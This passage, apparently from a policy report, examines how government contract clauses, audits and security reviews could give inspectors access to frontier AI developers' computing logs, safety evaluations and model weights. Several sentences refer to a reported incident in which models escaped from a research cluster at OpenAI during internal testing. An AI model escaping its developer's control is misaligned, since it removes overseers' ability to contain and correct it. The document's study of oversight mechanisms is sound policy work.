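The Pentagon now wants to collect cost data without asking for each record. *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg ordered officials to develop software that would draw the data directly from contractors' financial systems. His memo also calls for more cost transparency at every level of the supply chain on contracts of $10 million or more, whether or not the firm has to certify its data. The memo does not explain how the software would work or who would pay for it. The Aerospace Industries Association, a contractors'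 trade group, warned that the approach could slow purchases and discourage companies from working with the Pentagon. John Ferrari, a retired Army general, thought the system might standardize how firms supply data without giving the Pentagon unrestricted access.

A similar connection to a developer's computing logs would make compute accounting much easier, because inspectors would no longer depend on files the company had selected. It would still miss any computers the company had left out of the system. The Pentagon also has trouble collecting even the data that contractors already have to send, with thousands of their cost and software reports overdue.

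### Making a refusal expensive

DCAA can put financial pressure on a firm without going to court. If a firm withholds records that support a proposed price, the auditor questions the affected costs, advising the contracting officer not to accept them. The auditor does the same with progress payments, which the government makes during the work. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, DCAA suspends payment of those costs. If the refusal is so broad that an audit is impractical, the auditor may consider suspending payments on all affected contracts until the firm complies. The audit report also describes the missing records and explains why DCAA needed them, which can make the firm's next negotiation harder.

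A suspension is temporary, but the contracting officer can also permanently disallow a cost if the firm's records don't adequately support it. Officers often disagree with the auditors. In fiscal year 2025, they agreed with DCAA on 42.6 percent of the costs it questioned in audits of past spending, up from 31.4 percent the year before, according to Reynolds's *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*.

The Pentagon can also withhold money because a firm's business systems are unreliable, even if nobody has found a billing error. The rule, clause 252.242-7005 of the defense supplement to the FAR, dates from 2011 and covers six systems: accounting, estimating, purchasing, materials, government property, and the tracking of cost and schedule. If the contracting officer finds a material weakness in one of them (called a "significant deficiency" until January 2025), the government withholds 5 percent of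 certain payments. The total can reach 10 percent if several systems have weaknesses. The rate for a system falls to 2 percent once the firm is carrying out an acceptable plan to fix the problem, and the firm gets the money back when the problem is fixed. The Pentagon is rewriting its supplement along with the FAR, so newer contracts may have different terms.

This gives DCAA a way around *Newport News I*. GAO found that when one company refused to share its internal audits, DCAA reported the refusal as a deficiency in the company's accounting system, because DCAA could not tell whether the company was catching and correcting its own mistakes. If the contracting officer agreed that this was a material weakness, the refusal could cost the company 5 percent of its payments, even though no court would order it to hand over the audits.

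The withholding clause applies only to contracts under the Cost Accounting Standards, a set of rules that make contractors account for costs consistently. Reynolds notes that the threshold for these standards is rising from $7.5 million to $35 million, so the clause will cover fewer contracts. Withholding is also a weaker threat to firms that rely less on federal money. A shipyard that does 98 percent of its work for the government has to take a 5 percent withholding seriously, but a developer with mostly private customers might decide that keeping its secrets is worth more than the withheld money.

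### Results and quality

In the 2025 fiscal year, DCAA issued 2,480 audit reports and 7,047 memos, examined $788.4 billion in contract costs and claimed $5.3 billion in savings, or about $7.60 for every dollar it spent. Reynolds reports that audits of proposed prices return $16.20 per dollar, compared with only $1.80 for audits of costs already incurred. Auditors have more influence before the contract is signed, while the firm still wants the deal, and the same would probably be true of AI inspectors.

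These are DCAA's own figures, and the agency's work has not always been good. In 2008 GAO confirmed allegations that supervisors at DCAA offices in California had dropped findings without adequate evidence and that one office had agreed with a contractor in advance to limit an audit. GAO then examined 69 audits and related assignments across the country. In 2009 it reported serious problems with 65 of them, including too little testing and compromised independence, and largely blamed pressure to turn out reports. DCAA withdrew 80 audit reports.

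Long contact with one firm can make an auditor better informed but also more accommodating, so a resident inspector at an AI developer would need safeguards against becoming too lenient. DCAA's current independence rules are meant to address bias for or against a firm. If a firm complains that an auditor is biased and DCAA finds enough basis for an inquiry, it removes the auditor from the affected audits until the inquiry ends. This is fair to the firm, but a company could also use complaints to have an awkward inspector temporarily removed.

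Outside auditors are not an easy substitute for DCAA's staff. Congress told DCAA to use private accountants to help clear a backlog of audits of past costs, and the accountants have done some of this work since 2020. GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2025) found that this freed DCAA's staff for riskier audits, but also noted that the Pentagon's Inspector General had found limits in the quality of the accountants' work.

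### A developer's safety evaluations

A frontier developer's internal safety evaluations are much more like the shipyard's internal audits than its invoices. The developer's staff judge how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. They usually evaluate the model as a whole, not for one customer's contract, and they write partly for their own management. Under *Newport News I*, DCAA could check the safety team's costs to the extent that the company charged them to the government, but it could not demand the team's conclusions.

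Test logs and scores are more objective than a written risk assessment, but that alone would not entitle DCAA to see them. *Newport News II* covers objective records that help verify costs, and a log of a model's answers to dangerous questions has no obvious bearing on costs.

Computing records are more promising. If a developer charged the government for a share of a data center under a cost-reimbursement contract, an auditor would need to know what else the data center was used for, as with the sublet warehouse. DCAA might have a good claim to the usage logs for the whole building, which could reveal an undeclared training run. The developer would fight this, and a court might limit DCAA to usage totals.

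DCAA also has some experience checking equipment. It recently completed a pilot on the accuracy of contractors' inventories of government property, covering 27 Air Force contracts with equipment in 93 locations. Checking whether AI chips are where a developer says they are would be similar work, although the government usually doesn't own those chips.

A reasonable argument for keeping safety evaluations closed is that safety researchers who expect an official to read every draft may write less down, or send it through the company's lawyers. Wilkinson accepted that internal auditing may depend on candor, and that candor may depend on confidentiality. Read-only access, which several defense contractors already allow, might ease this worry, as might a limit on use like the one Congress adopted in 2013. But a limit that strict would defeat much of the purpose of inspection, because inspectors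 could use an evaluation only to judge whether the company's testing process was sound, not to act on a finding that a model was dangerous.

If the government wants these evaluations, its contracts should name them. Congress has defined "records" more broadly since 1988, which might help DCAA if it went back to court, but the agency's officials still treated *Newport News I* as an obstacle in 2011. A clause that expressly covered safety evaluations would meet Wilkinson's demand for a specific authorization, whereas one that referred only to "records" would probably lead to the same dispute.

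## How the government inspects companies that hold security clearances

In the Newport News case, defense auditors could check what the shipyard spent but not how well it managed itself. Security inspectors have broader authority, because a company that wants classified work agrees to let the government assess how well it guards secrets. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of these assessments, and its inspectors can enter buildings, examine computer systems and question staff in private.

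### Getting a clearance

A company needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance and cannot apply for one itself, under the federal eligibility rule (eCFR, *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*). The sponsor can be a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance, and it must have a real need to share classified information with the company. That need can arise as early as the bidding stage. DCSA therefore couldn't clear a frontier developer and then inspect it just because its models were dangerous.

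The company must be a U.S. entity located in the United States, with a record of lawful conduct and without too much foreign control. It must name a senior manager who is accountable for the facility, a security officer, and an official who runs a program to spot employees who might leak or steal secrets. All three need personal clearances. DCSA can require other influential directors and owners to get clearances, or let the board pass a resolution that bars them from classified information.

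According to DCSA's *The Facility Clearance Process* (2024), the agency receives nearly 2,300 sponsorship requests a year and rejects half of them. It also rejects more than 70 percent of the document packages companies submit. It still issues about 1,200 clearances a year, so many companies presumably correct their packages and resubmit them.

### What the company signs

The company then signs the Department of Defense Security Agreement, known as DD Form 441. Section II of the March 2020 edition lets government representatives inspect, at reasonable intervals, the premises and working methods that the company uses to meet the security rule (Department of Defense, 2020). If they find faults, the government must send the company a written report.

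The standard audit clause applies to one contract, but this agreement covers all classified work the government has bought or may buy from the company. It also incorporates the whole security rule, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The government can revise that rule when it decides that national security requires it, and only has to notify the company. The same power would be useful in an AI agreement, since a technical standard for guarding model weights could be out of date within a year. A developer's lawyers would probably resist duties that can grow after signing, but thousands of defense companies have accepted them.

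Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' written notice, but its terms continue for as long as the company possesses classified information. A company therefore cannot avoid inspection by ending the agreement while keeping that information. The government pays nothing under the agreement, though a separate contract may cover security costs.

### A security review from start to finish

DCSA decides how often and how thoroughly to review each facility. Pentagon guidance sets a baseline of one review every 12 or 18 months. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) describes software that scores facilities on 17 risk indicators to help DCSA choose which to review first. DCSA's 2024 guidance listed key risks including technologies that foreign adversaries want and long gaps since the last review. A cleared frontier developer would presumably be a high priority for review.

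DCSA usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced. Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, a review can extend to employees and to "all areas and receptacles under the control of the contractor". That is much broader than the audit clause, which covers only the plants, or parts of them, that perform the contract. Inspectors must try not to intrude unnecessarily on employees' belongings, and a company representative must be present when they look inside a container that isn't authorized to hold classified material.

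The company must arrange for officials to interview employees privately during working hours. An employee may say more when no manager is in the room. When officials investigate a particular person, the company must also hand over relevant personnel, security and cybersecurity records. Part 117 also requires companies to tell staff about government hotlines for reporting security problems.

Usually, industrial security representatives review the security program as a whole, and information system security professionals examine the computers that hold classified data. According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, the review team compares the company's internal processes with the rule, discusses how an adversary might approach the facility, and checks whether the company has fixed earlier faults.

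The inspectors also get the company's own account of its weaknesses. At least once a year, a cleared company must inspect itself and write a formal report on what it found and how it dealt with the problems. It must keep the report for DCSA until after the next government review, and the senior manager must certify in writing that the company carried out the inspection and took appropriate corrective action. Because the rule specifically covers this report, a company can't withhold it the way Newport News withheld its internal audits.

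At the end of a review, DCSA rates the facility as superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. The agency finds 99 percent of facilities in "general conformity", meaning that the review found no critical or systemic vulnerabilities and no serious security issues, and it rates these facilities satisfactory or higher. Passing therefore doesn't help much in telling a careful company from a mediocre one, though the high pass rate may mean that cleared companies are good at security. DCSA describes the process as collaborative, and its inspectors advise companies as well as grade them.

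After the review, the company gets a timetable for fixing its vulnerabilities. GAO counted 1,032 open vulnerabilities in September 2025, of which 78 percent had been open for 90 days or less. Most of the 1,032 concerned procedures, training, reporting and decisions about who may see classified information, while about one in nine concerned information system security. DCSA also recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in the 2025 fiscal year. Contractors reported most of these themselves, typically after classified information ended up on an unclassified system.

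A company that refuses to fix its faults or admit inspectors can lose its clearance. DCSA can invalidate the clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the customer agrees. DCSA can also revoke the clearance, and the company then has to return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. Revocation could put a company out of business if it depends on classified work. A frontier developer with millions of private customers would lose only its classified business, and an agency that depended on its model might lobby to keep the contract going.

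### How much DCSA manages to inspect

The system covers more than 12,500 facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems. In the 2025 fiscal year, DCSA had 479 people on this work, spent $163.2 million and completed 4,634 reviews, according to GAO. It completed 4,692 the year before and 3,618 in 2023. The totals for 2024 and 2025 come to about 37 reviews a year for every 100 facilities, far fewer than it would take to review each facility every 12 or 18 months.

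DCSA told its superiors in 2023 that it had the resources to carry out the required oversight of only 25 to 30 percent of cleared companies, and recommended adding more than 400 staff. By September 2025 the Pentagon office responsible had not adopted any of DCSA's proposed options, and objected that the request lacked data and a clear link to policy requirements. DCSA officials say they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities for every year that a review is late.

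Some reviews are also remote. About 5,000 of the facilities hold no classified material, because their staff see it only at government sites or at other companies. A central DCSA office oversees these facilities so that regional inspectors can concentrate on the rest. Participants in all 12 of GAO's focus groups with DCSA staff complained that this office had too few people and did little to reduce risk. DCSA planned 800 to 1,200 remote reviews of such facilities for the 2026 fiscal year. A developer whose engineers saw classified information only inside a customer's building could fall into this group and might hold a clearance for years before an inspector visited its offices.

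GAO (2026) reports that the Pentagon produced a plan in August to address GAO's criticisms by the end of September 2027. The plan includes new review timelines based on risk. The number of sites would be less of a problem for AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Finding inspectors who understand large training clusters would be harder.

### Foreign owners and the company's board

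The controls on foreign ownership go further into a company's management than the audit clauses do. They apply when a foreign person or government has the power to influence the company's decisions in ways that could endanger classified information, whether or not it uses that power. Frontier developers raise so much capital that they could easily become subject to these rules. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest investors.

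A company has to declare its foreign owners, directors, debts, income and agreements on a government form, the SF 328, and report significant changes later. The Information Security Oversight Office (2026), the National Archives office that oversees the security program, describes a public meeting where an industry representative complained about the form's question on agreements with foreign persons. The representative said companies needed months of internal coordination to answer it and that it brought in irrelevant commercial deals.

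The required safeguards depend on how much influence the foreign owner has. If the owner has a small stake and no right to a board seat, a board resolution may be enough. A larger stake usually requires a formal agreement under which the company appoints outside directors. These directors must be U.S. citizens with clearances and no previous ties to the company or its foreign owner, and DCSA must approve them. In the strictest arrangements, called proxy agreements and voting trusts, cleared Americans exercise most of the foreign owner's voting rights.

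The outside directors or proxy holders join the company's cleared directors and officers on the Government Security Committee, a permanent committee of the board that oversees the handling of classified information and sensitive exports. The committee meets with DCSA every year and reports on how well the company has kept to the agreement. Companies also typically adopt plans to control visits, technology and electronic communications between themselves and the foreign owner.

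Outside directors can learn things that a visiting inspector would miss, because they sit in on decisions before the company carries them out. A director on an AI developer's board might hear about a training run months before it began. Unlike government inspectors, though, outside directors are paid by the company and owe duties to it. Their special job is to keep the foreign owner away from protected information, and they would need a different job description to watch for unsafe AI development. The controls do show that companies will accept government-approved people on their boards when they want the business badly enough.

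### Unclassified defense data

Much of what defense contractors handle is sensitive but unclassified, such as engineering drawings or software with a military use. DCSA's reviews generally don't cover this material, although the agency can check it alongside a review in some circumstances. Separate clauses in the defense supplement to the FAR cover it. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, restated the rules for using those clauses in July 2026.

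| Clause | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 252.204-7012 | Protect covered defense information and report cyber incidents |
| 252.240-7997 | Allow assessments against the security standard, NIST SP 800-171 |
| 252.204-7021 | Hold a required level of cybersecurity certification |
| 252.204-7025 | Tell bidders which level they need |

Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), contracting officers insert the first two clauses in most defense contracts, including those for commercial services, but not in contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items, which might include a standard AI subscription. The security standard, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists 110 requirements for matters such as access control and logging.

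Clause 252.240-7997 replaces clause 252.204-7020, which required contractors to give the government access to their facilities, systems and personnel for its assessments. In a medium assessment, the government mainly reads the company's documents and discusses them with its staff. In a high assessment, government personnel also verify that the protections work as described. A high assessment is close to what a verifier of AI developers would want for securing model weights, and the right of access is stated more directly than in the audit clause, which refers to records and plants.

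The clause on cyber incidents is also a useful model. A contractor must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it and submit any malicious software it has isolated. It must preserve images of the affected systems and relevant monitoring data for at least 90 days, so that the Pentagon can decide whether it wants them. On request, it must hand over the storage media or give officials access to the systems and equipment. A report does not by itself count as evidence that the company's security was inadequate, which removes one reason not to report an incident.

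METR and Redwood Research had no such right when they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. Clause 252.204-7012 would have given the Pentagon a claim to OpenAI's infrastructure data only if the incident had affected covered defense information or a system that handled it. The clause would probably not cover a model's escape from a research cluster that held no defense data.

### Private assessors and the suspended certification program

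For years contractors mostly assessed their own compliance with the standard. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program was supposed to change this in stages. At the first of its three levels, companies assess themselves. At Level 2, the contract determines whether the company or an accredited private firm does the assessment. Government assessors handle Level 3. Phase 1, which began in November 2025, relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have used private assessors much more widely from November 10, 2026.

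On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phases 2, 3 and 4 of CMMC. In its memorandum, quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, it blamed high costs, complicated timelines and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" for driving small and innovative companies away from defense work. Under a second memorandum, described by Byte Back (2026), contracting officers must remove requirements for private Level 2 certification and government Level 3 certification from solicitations and existing contracts.

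Phase 1 remains in force, and contractors must still meet the standard and report incidents. The Pentagon can still send its own assessors. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported in September that officials were reviewing more than 1,100 responses from industry, and that over half of the respondents supported the pause. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wanted the program to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes.

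The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program uses accredited private assessors to check suppliers against a published list of 110 requirements. The Pentagon spent years building a market of these assessors and still judged that it had too few. Private inspection of frontier AI could face a worse shortage, because qualified assessors are scarcer and have no agreed list to work from. However, CMMC had to serve a huge number of small suppliers that struggled with the cost, which a company spending billions of dollars on chips could easily afford.

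### Which AI developers do classified work

Outsiders cannot easily tell which frontier developers hold facility clearances. Companies are not allowed to use a clearance for advertising or promotion, though they may advertise jobs that require one. Announcements about classified networks give some indirect evidence.

In November 2024 Anthropic, the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would offer Claude models in a Palantir system approved for data up to the Secret level. In June 2025 Anthropic said that national security agencies were already using specialized Claude models in classified settings. Google announced in April 2025 that it would offer its Gemini models on isolated servers authorized for Secret and Top Secret work. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks and said that its cleared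 engineers would be involved.

These announcements do not prove that each developer had a clearance, or that each arrangement was still active in late 2026. A cleared cloud company can host a model for an agency without giving the developer any classified information. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence, because a contractor's employees may not see classified information until the government has found the company itself eligible. But a developer might put its classified work in a subsidiary. DCSA considers parents and subsidiaries separately, and can let a parent formally exclude itself from classified information instead of getting a clearance. The part of the company that trains new models could then stay outside the regular reviews.

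### What a clean result means for model weights

All these inspections test whether a company protects information that belongs to the government or that the company handles for it. Nobody can tell from a superior DCSA rating how much computing the company used last year, whether it conducted its safety tests honestly, or whether it is training an undeclared model. An inspector could in principle walk through a model-training data center looking for misplaced classified documents, but would have no obvious basis for asking what the chips were computing.

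These inspections overlap most with AI verification in the security of model weights. If a developer trains or adapts a model on classified data, the weights may reveal classified information. The developer would then have to keep them on an approved classified system, where DCSA could examine the access controls, the logs and the people with access. Weights that a developer produces for a defense contract might also count as covered defense information, in which case the cybersecurity clauses would apply and the Pentagon's own assessors could check compliance.

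The government usually cannot classify a developer's ordinary commercial model weights, however much damage their theft might do. Under the executive order on classification, it can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. A model that a company has trained with its own money on its own data usually meets none of these conditions.

Security measures for classified work could also help protect a company's model weights. DCSA's *ISL 2026-01* (2026) confirms that the agency assesses cleared companies' insider threat programs, which combine security, personnel and computer records to identify employees who may be a danger. Such a program should catch an employee who plans to walk out with a model on a USB stick. A company that already runs one for its classified work could extend it to everyone with access to its weights, and many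 of the same guards, badge systems and managers might serve both.

DCSA wouldn't normally check whether the company had done so, though. A developer may keep one copy of a model on a classified network and many others on its commercial servers, and a thief needs only one. The copy DCSA inspects is likely to be the best guarded, so a good rating for the classified network is weak evidence that the other copies are secure.

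## What the law lets the government demand as a condition of a contract

The audit clauses, the security agreement and the cybersecurity clauses apply only to companies that sign them. Without a signed agreement, officials would usually need a warrant to enter a company's private offices, because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Whether a contract could give inspectors access to a frontier developer's training runs depends on how far a company can waive its rights, and on who in the government has the authority to ask it to.

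### The Navy contractor's cancelled check

In the 1940s a contractor named Zap did experimental work on airplane wings for the Navy, which paid his costs plus a fixed fee. To get the business, he had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts and records. FBI agents audited his books at his office during business hours, and when one of them asked for a particular cancelled check, Zap's bookkeeper handed it over. Prosecutors used the check to convict Zap of defrauding the government.

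Zap argued that the agents had violated his Fourth Amendment rights. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Zap v. United States* (1946), reasoning that he had voluntarily given up his claims to privacy in business documents related to the contracts. It also noted that the agents had come during regular hours, with his staff's full cooperation, and had not used force. The agents who audited him were criminal investigators. This matters to AI developers because records that a company opens under a contract can end up in a prosecution, unless the contract limits their use.

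On March 3, 1947, the U.S. Supreme Court vacated its 1946 judgment upholding the conviction and ordered the trial court to dismiss the indictment. It cited *Ballard*, a case about the exclusion of women from federal juries in California, so the reversal had nothing to do with the search. Although the 1946 judgment no longer stands, judges still refer to its reasoning, and a federal court in Washington cited the case as recently as October 2024.

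Courts now treat *Zap* as an example of the rule that officials don't need a warrant when someone has consented to a search, as Johnson (1982) explained in *First Alabama Bank of Montgomery v. Raymond J. Donovan*. Judges then have to decide what the company agreed to.

### Equal-opportunity reviews

The government has also used contracts to inspect companies for reasons unrelated to cost. The best-tested example is *Executive Order 11246* (National Archives, 1965), which made contractors promise not to discriminate in employment, to give the Labor Department all the information it required, and to open their "books, records, and accounts" to investigators checking compliance. Contractors had to put the same terms into their subcontracts. A company that broke these promises could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones.

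The order applied to all of a contractor's facilities, except those the Secretary of Labor exempted as entirely separate from the government work. A factory that had never made anything for a federal agency could therefore be reviewed because another part of the company had a contract. This is the closest precedent for an AI clause that covers a developer's whole business.

The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) carried out the reviews. It usually started with a desk audit, in which staff analyzed the company's data at their own office. They could then visit the company and take information away for further study.

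First Alabama Bank, which held federal deposits and handled savings bonds, refused a government review in 1979. It had recently been through three government reviews and years of discrimination lawsuits, and it regarded another review as harassment. The Labor Department barred the bank from government contracts. A federal appeals court found that the bank had consented to reviews by signing its contracts, but only to reviews that were reasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

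To decide whether a review was reasonable, Johnson used a test with three parts:

- The law must authorize the search.
- The search must be properly limited in scope.
- The agency must have a sound reason for choosing that company, such as specific evidence of a violation or a plan based on neutral criteria.

The Labor Department had picked First Alabama because it was one of twelve banks in its region with more than 50 employees and over $50,000 in government contracts. Johnson accepted this as neutral. The bank had also signed a promise to provide the documents, which weakened its claim to privacy in them. The court upheld the ban, but only until the bank handed over the information, because bans are meant to get companies to comply rather than to punish them.

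A hospital had more success resisting a federal review in the Fifth Circuit's *U.S. v. Harris Methodist Fort Worth* (1992). The federal health department wanted a large set of records on how the hospital granted privileges to doctors, and relied on assurances the hospital had signed to get federal money. The trial judge blocked the review after finding that a regional director had chosen the hospital arbitrarily. The appeals court likewise read such assurances as consent only to reasonable searches.

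### Records are easier to get than entry

The most useful case for an AI inspector is *United Space Alliance, LLC v. Solis et al.* (Lamberth 2011). United Space worked on human spaceflight at Cape Canaveral, Florida. In 2009 OFCCP ran the company's pay data through its standard screening formula, which did not indicate discrimination, but two officials were still suspicious. One calculated that 75.7 percent of the women worked in job groups where women earned less than men on average, while 17.7 percent of the men worked in groups where men earned less. OFCCP asked for 18 further items of pay data on individual employees. United Space refused to provide them on OFCCP's terms or to allow a visit, and sued when the Labor Department ordered it to produce the data.

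Lamberth ruled for the government and said companies must accept such investigations if they want to work as federal contractors. A demand for documents is lawful if it is relevant, specific and limited enough not to be unreasonably burdensome, even if the agency has no evidence of a violation. Officials who want to enter private areas without the company's consent must meet a stricter standard, similar to the one for choosing companies in *First Alabama*. Lamberth applied the easier test because the Labor Department had demanded only the data.

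Other contractors had little more success. *Challenges to OFCCP Audits Baffle Some, Inspire Others* (Bridgeford, 2016) reported that OFCCP had so far settled or won its Fourth Amendment disputes with companies including Frito-Lay and Bank of America. In a later case described by Perkins Coie, a judge ordered Convergys to hand over documents or risk losing all its government contracts.

An AI agency could therefore defend a contractual right to computing logs fairly easily, as long as it asked for specific logs and could explain why they mattered. A right to enter a data center is harder to defend if the clause mentions only records. If the clause expressly covers the building, the company has consented to entry, but an inspector would still need a fair basis for the visit. There are so few frontier developers that the government could inspect all of them once a year. It could also inspect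 after a reported incident, such as the models' escape at OpenAI. Inspecting a company because its chief executive had criticized the president would be very hard to defend.

Whether the Fourth Amendment or ordinary contract law governs these inspections is still an open question. In *United Space Alliance*, the government did not dispute that the Fourth Amendment applied, so Lamberth assumed this without deciding it. In a future dispute, the government could argue that a company that signs a detailed inspection clause is simply bound by its terms. *Zap* gives this argument some support, but the later cases suggest that judges would still ask whether the inspection was reasonable.

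### When a condition goes too far

A condition may also be unlawful even if the company consented to it. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government generally may not use a benefit to pressure someone into giving up a constitutional right, especially when the condition has little to do with the benefit.

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use that money to control what a group says outside the funded program. Congress had funded groups fighting AIDS abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution, and the Court struck down that condition.

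That case was about speech, and courts may not apply the same distinction to searches. A developer would still ask them to. It could argue that inspecting the model an agency has bought helps define the purchase, while inspecting the company's other research uses the purchase to control something outside it. The government's best reply is that inspectors would only look at the research, not tell the company what to say or build.

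### From Executive Order 11246 to the DEI clause

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 in January 2025, ending a program that had lasted almost sixty years. The revocation did not change contractors' separate duties toward disabled workers and veterans, which Congress imposed by statute.

Trump used the same method in a March 2026 order that required contractors to promise not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities" (diversity, equity and inclusion). According to Faegre Drinker's *FAR Council Issues Model Deviation FAR Clause and Guidance*, the FAR Council published a model clause for the order, numbered 52.222-90, with a memo dated April 17.

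Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), the contract for a government physics laboratory, contains the full clause. The contractor must provide all the information and reports the contracting officer requires to check compliance, and give access to its books, records and accounts. It must report subcontractors' possible violations if it knows or could reasonably know of them. It can lose the contract and future business over a violation. The contractor also accepts that its compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes a suit under the False Claims Act easier.

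This access right covers far more contracts than the audit of certified cost data, which now starts at $10 million. ArentFox Schiff's *New FAR Clause Bans ‘Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities’ by Federal Contractors* puts the threshold at $15,000, including for commercial purchases. Subcontractors at every level must also accept the clause, unless they deliver or perform outside the United States. DCI Consulting's *FAR 52.222-90 Explained* warns that the clause may result in 6,825 audits a year.

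A frontier developer that has signed a new contract with a federal agency since the spring has therefore probably agreed to open some of its records for a purpose unrelated to cost. Those records concern hiring, staff training programs and similar matters, and the developer's promises apply "in connection with the performance of work under this contract." An official could not use the clause to ask for training-run logs. But the government has shown that it can write a new access clause and start adding it to ordinary commercial contracts within a month of a president's order.

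Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., have sued to challenge the clause (Law360, *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal*). In July, they asked a federal judge in Maryland to throw out the agencies' implementation of the order (Law360, *States Seek Win Over Trump Admin In DEI Contracts Dispute*). The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the order was within settled law (Law360, *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO*).

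On October 14, 2026, a federal judge declined to block President Trump's order targeting DEI by federal contractors (Wiessner 2026, *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reported that the challengers had not shown that the order probably violated free speech. This early ruling was about speech, so it is weak evidence of whether a president could demand access to a company's AI research.

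### The president's power over purchasing

Presidents usually base such orders on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act. Congress passed it to create "an economical and efficient system" for government purchasing, and it lets the president issue orders to carry it out. Presidents have used the act to address discrimination, inflation and vaccines, though it mentions none of them.

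The leading case is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Jimmy Carter had set voluntary limits on wage and price increases to fight inflation, and required companies with large federal contracts to certify that they were following them. Labor unions sued. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the requirement because lower prices would save the government money. Phillips (1981) later pointed out in *Liberty Mutual Insurance Company v. Everett Friedman* that the judges took great care to base the decision on this close link, or "nexus", between the order and the cost of government purchases.

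Phillips's own case shows what happens when the link is weak. Liberty Mutual sold workers' compensation insurance to companies with federal contracts. It had not signed a contract containing the equal-opportunity terms, but the Labor Department treated it as a subcontractor and wanted it to follow Executive Order 11246. The appeals court refused to require this because any effect on the government's costs was "too attenuated." Each policy covered all of a customer's employees, whether or not they did federal work, and the government had no findings on how much the insurance added to contract prices and no evidence that insurers were excluding minority workers.

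Phillips contrasted this with *Contractors Association* (1971), in which another court had allowed the government to apply the order to construction projects it helped fund. Officials in that case had held public hearings and found that unions in six trades were excluding minority workers, which could raise costs and delay projects. An administration that wants to inspect AI developers would be wise to collect similar evidence before writing a clause.

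A president also can't use purchasing rules to override another statute. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court struck down an order against contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labor law gave employers the right to hire those replacements. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose* (2012) covers the case.

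Courts became more skeptical after September 2021, when President Joe Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, making contracts cheaper and more efficient. Three federal appeals courts rejected this argument in 2022 and early 2023, although it was much like the one in *Kahn*. They doubted that a purchasing law allowed a president to set health rules for a large part of the American workforce. The Fifth Circuit said the same reasoning would let a president require contractors' employees to lose weight, since obesity also causes absences.

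Two of these courts relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize executive action of great economic or political importance. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023, finding that the doctrine did not apply to the president and that the vaccine requirement was lawful anyway. Biden revoked the requirement the next month, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated its decision because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never ruled on the contractor requirement, so the limits of the president's purchasing power are still uncertain.

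### A narrow clause and a broad one

Suppose the government drafted two inspection clauses. The narrow clause would let inspectors check only the model an agency buys, including how the developer trained it, tested it and protects its weights. The broad clause would cover all of the developer's training, including for models it never sells.

The narrow clause would probably be lawful. An agency has an obvious interest in whether a product works as promised, and a stolen model could help an attacker find weaknesses in the agency's systems. The main obstacle is the government's preference for buying commercial software on ordinary commercial terms. The rewritten Part 12 in *FAR Overhaul* generally bars officials from requiring technical information about commercial software that the seller doesn't customarily give to the public. The government could change that rule or approve a deviation from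 it, within the limits of the procurement statutes.

The best argument for the broad clause is that an AI developer's products are hard to separate from the rest of its work. An unreleased model may soon become an update to the service an agency subscribes to, or help write the code for that update. The same staff and security systems may protect both the unreleased model and the one the agency uses. If an internal model escapes or a thief gets into the company's network, the agency's model could also be compromised, and the government could lose a supplier it depends on. The Hugging Face incident showed that this kind of failure can start during internal testing.

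The government could also point out that Executive Order 11246 covered contractors' separate facilities for decades. Carter's wage and price limits applied to a company's general business, not just its federal contracts. The broad clause would require less of a company than the vaccine requirement did, because it would let inspectors look at training without controlling how the company does it. The clause would avoid the argument over "directly pertinent" records that the GAO lost in *Bowsher v. Merck*, because it would name training records explicitly.

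The best argument against the broad clause is that its real purpose would be to regulate AI. A developer might train a drug-research model that no agency will ever use, on chips that no contract pays for. Inspecting that training run would affect the price or quality of the agency's subscription about as little as applying equal-opportunity rules to the insurer Liberty Mutual affected the price of federal contracts. If a possible effect on a supplier's reliability were enough to justify inspection, a president could inspect almost anything at almost any large company.

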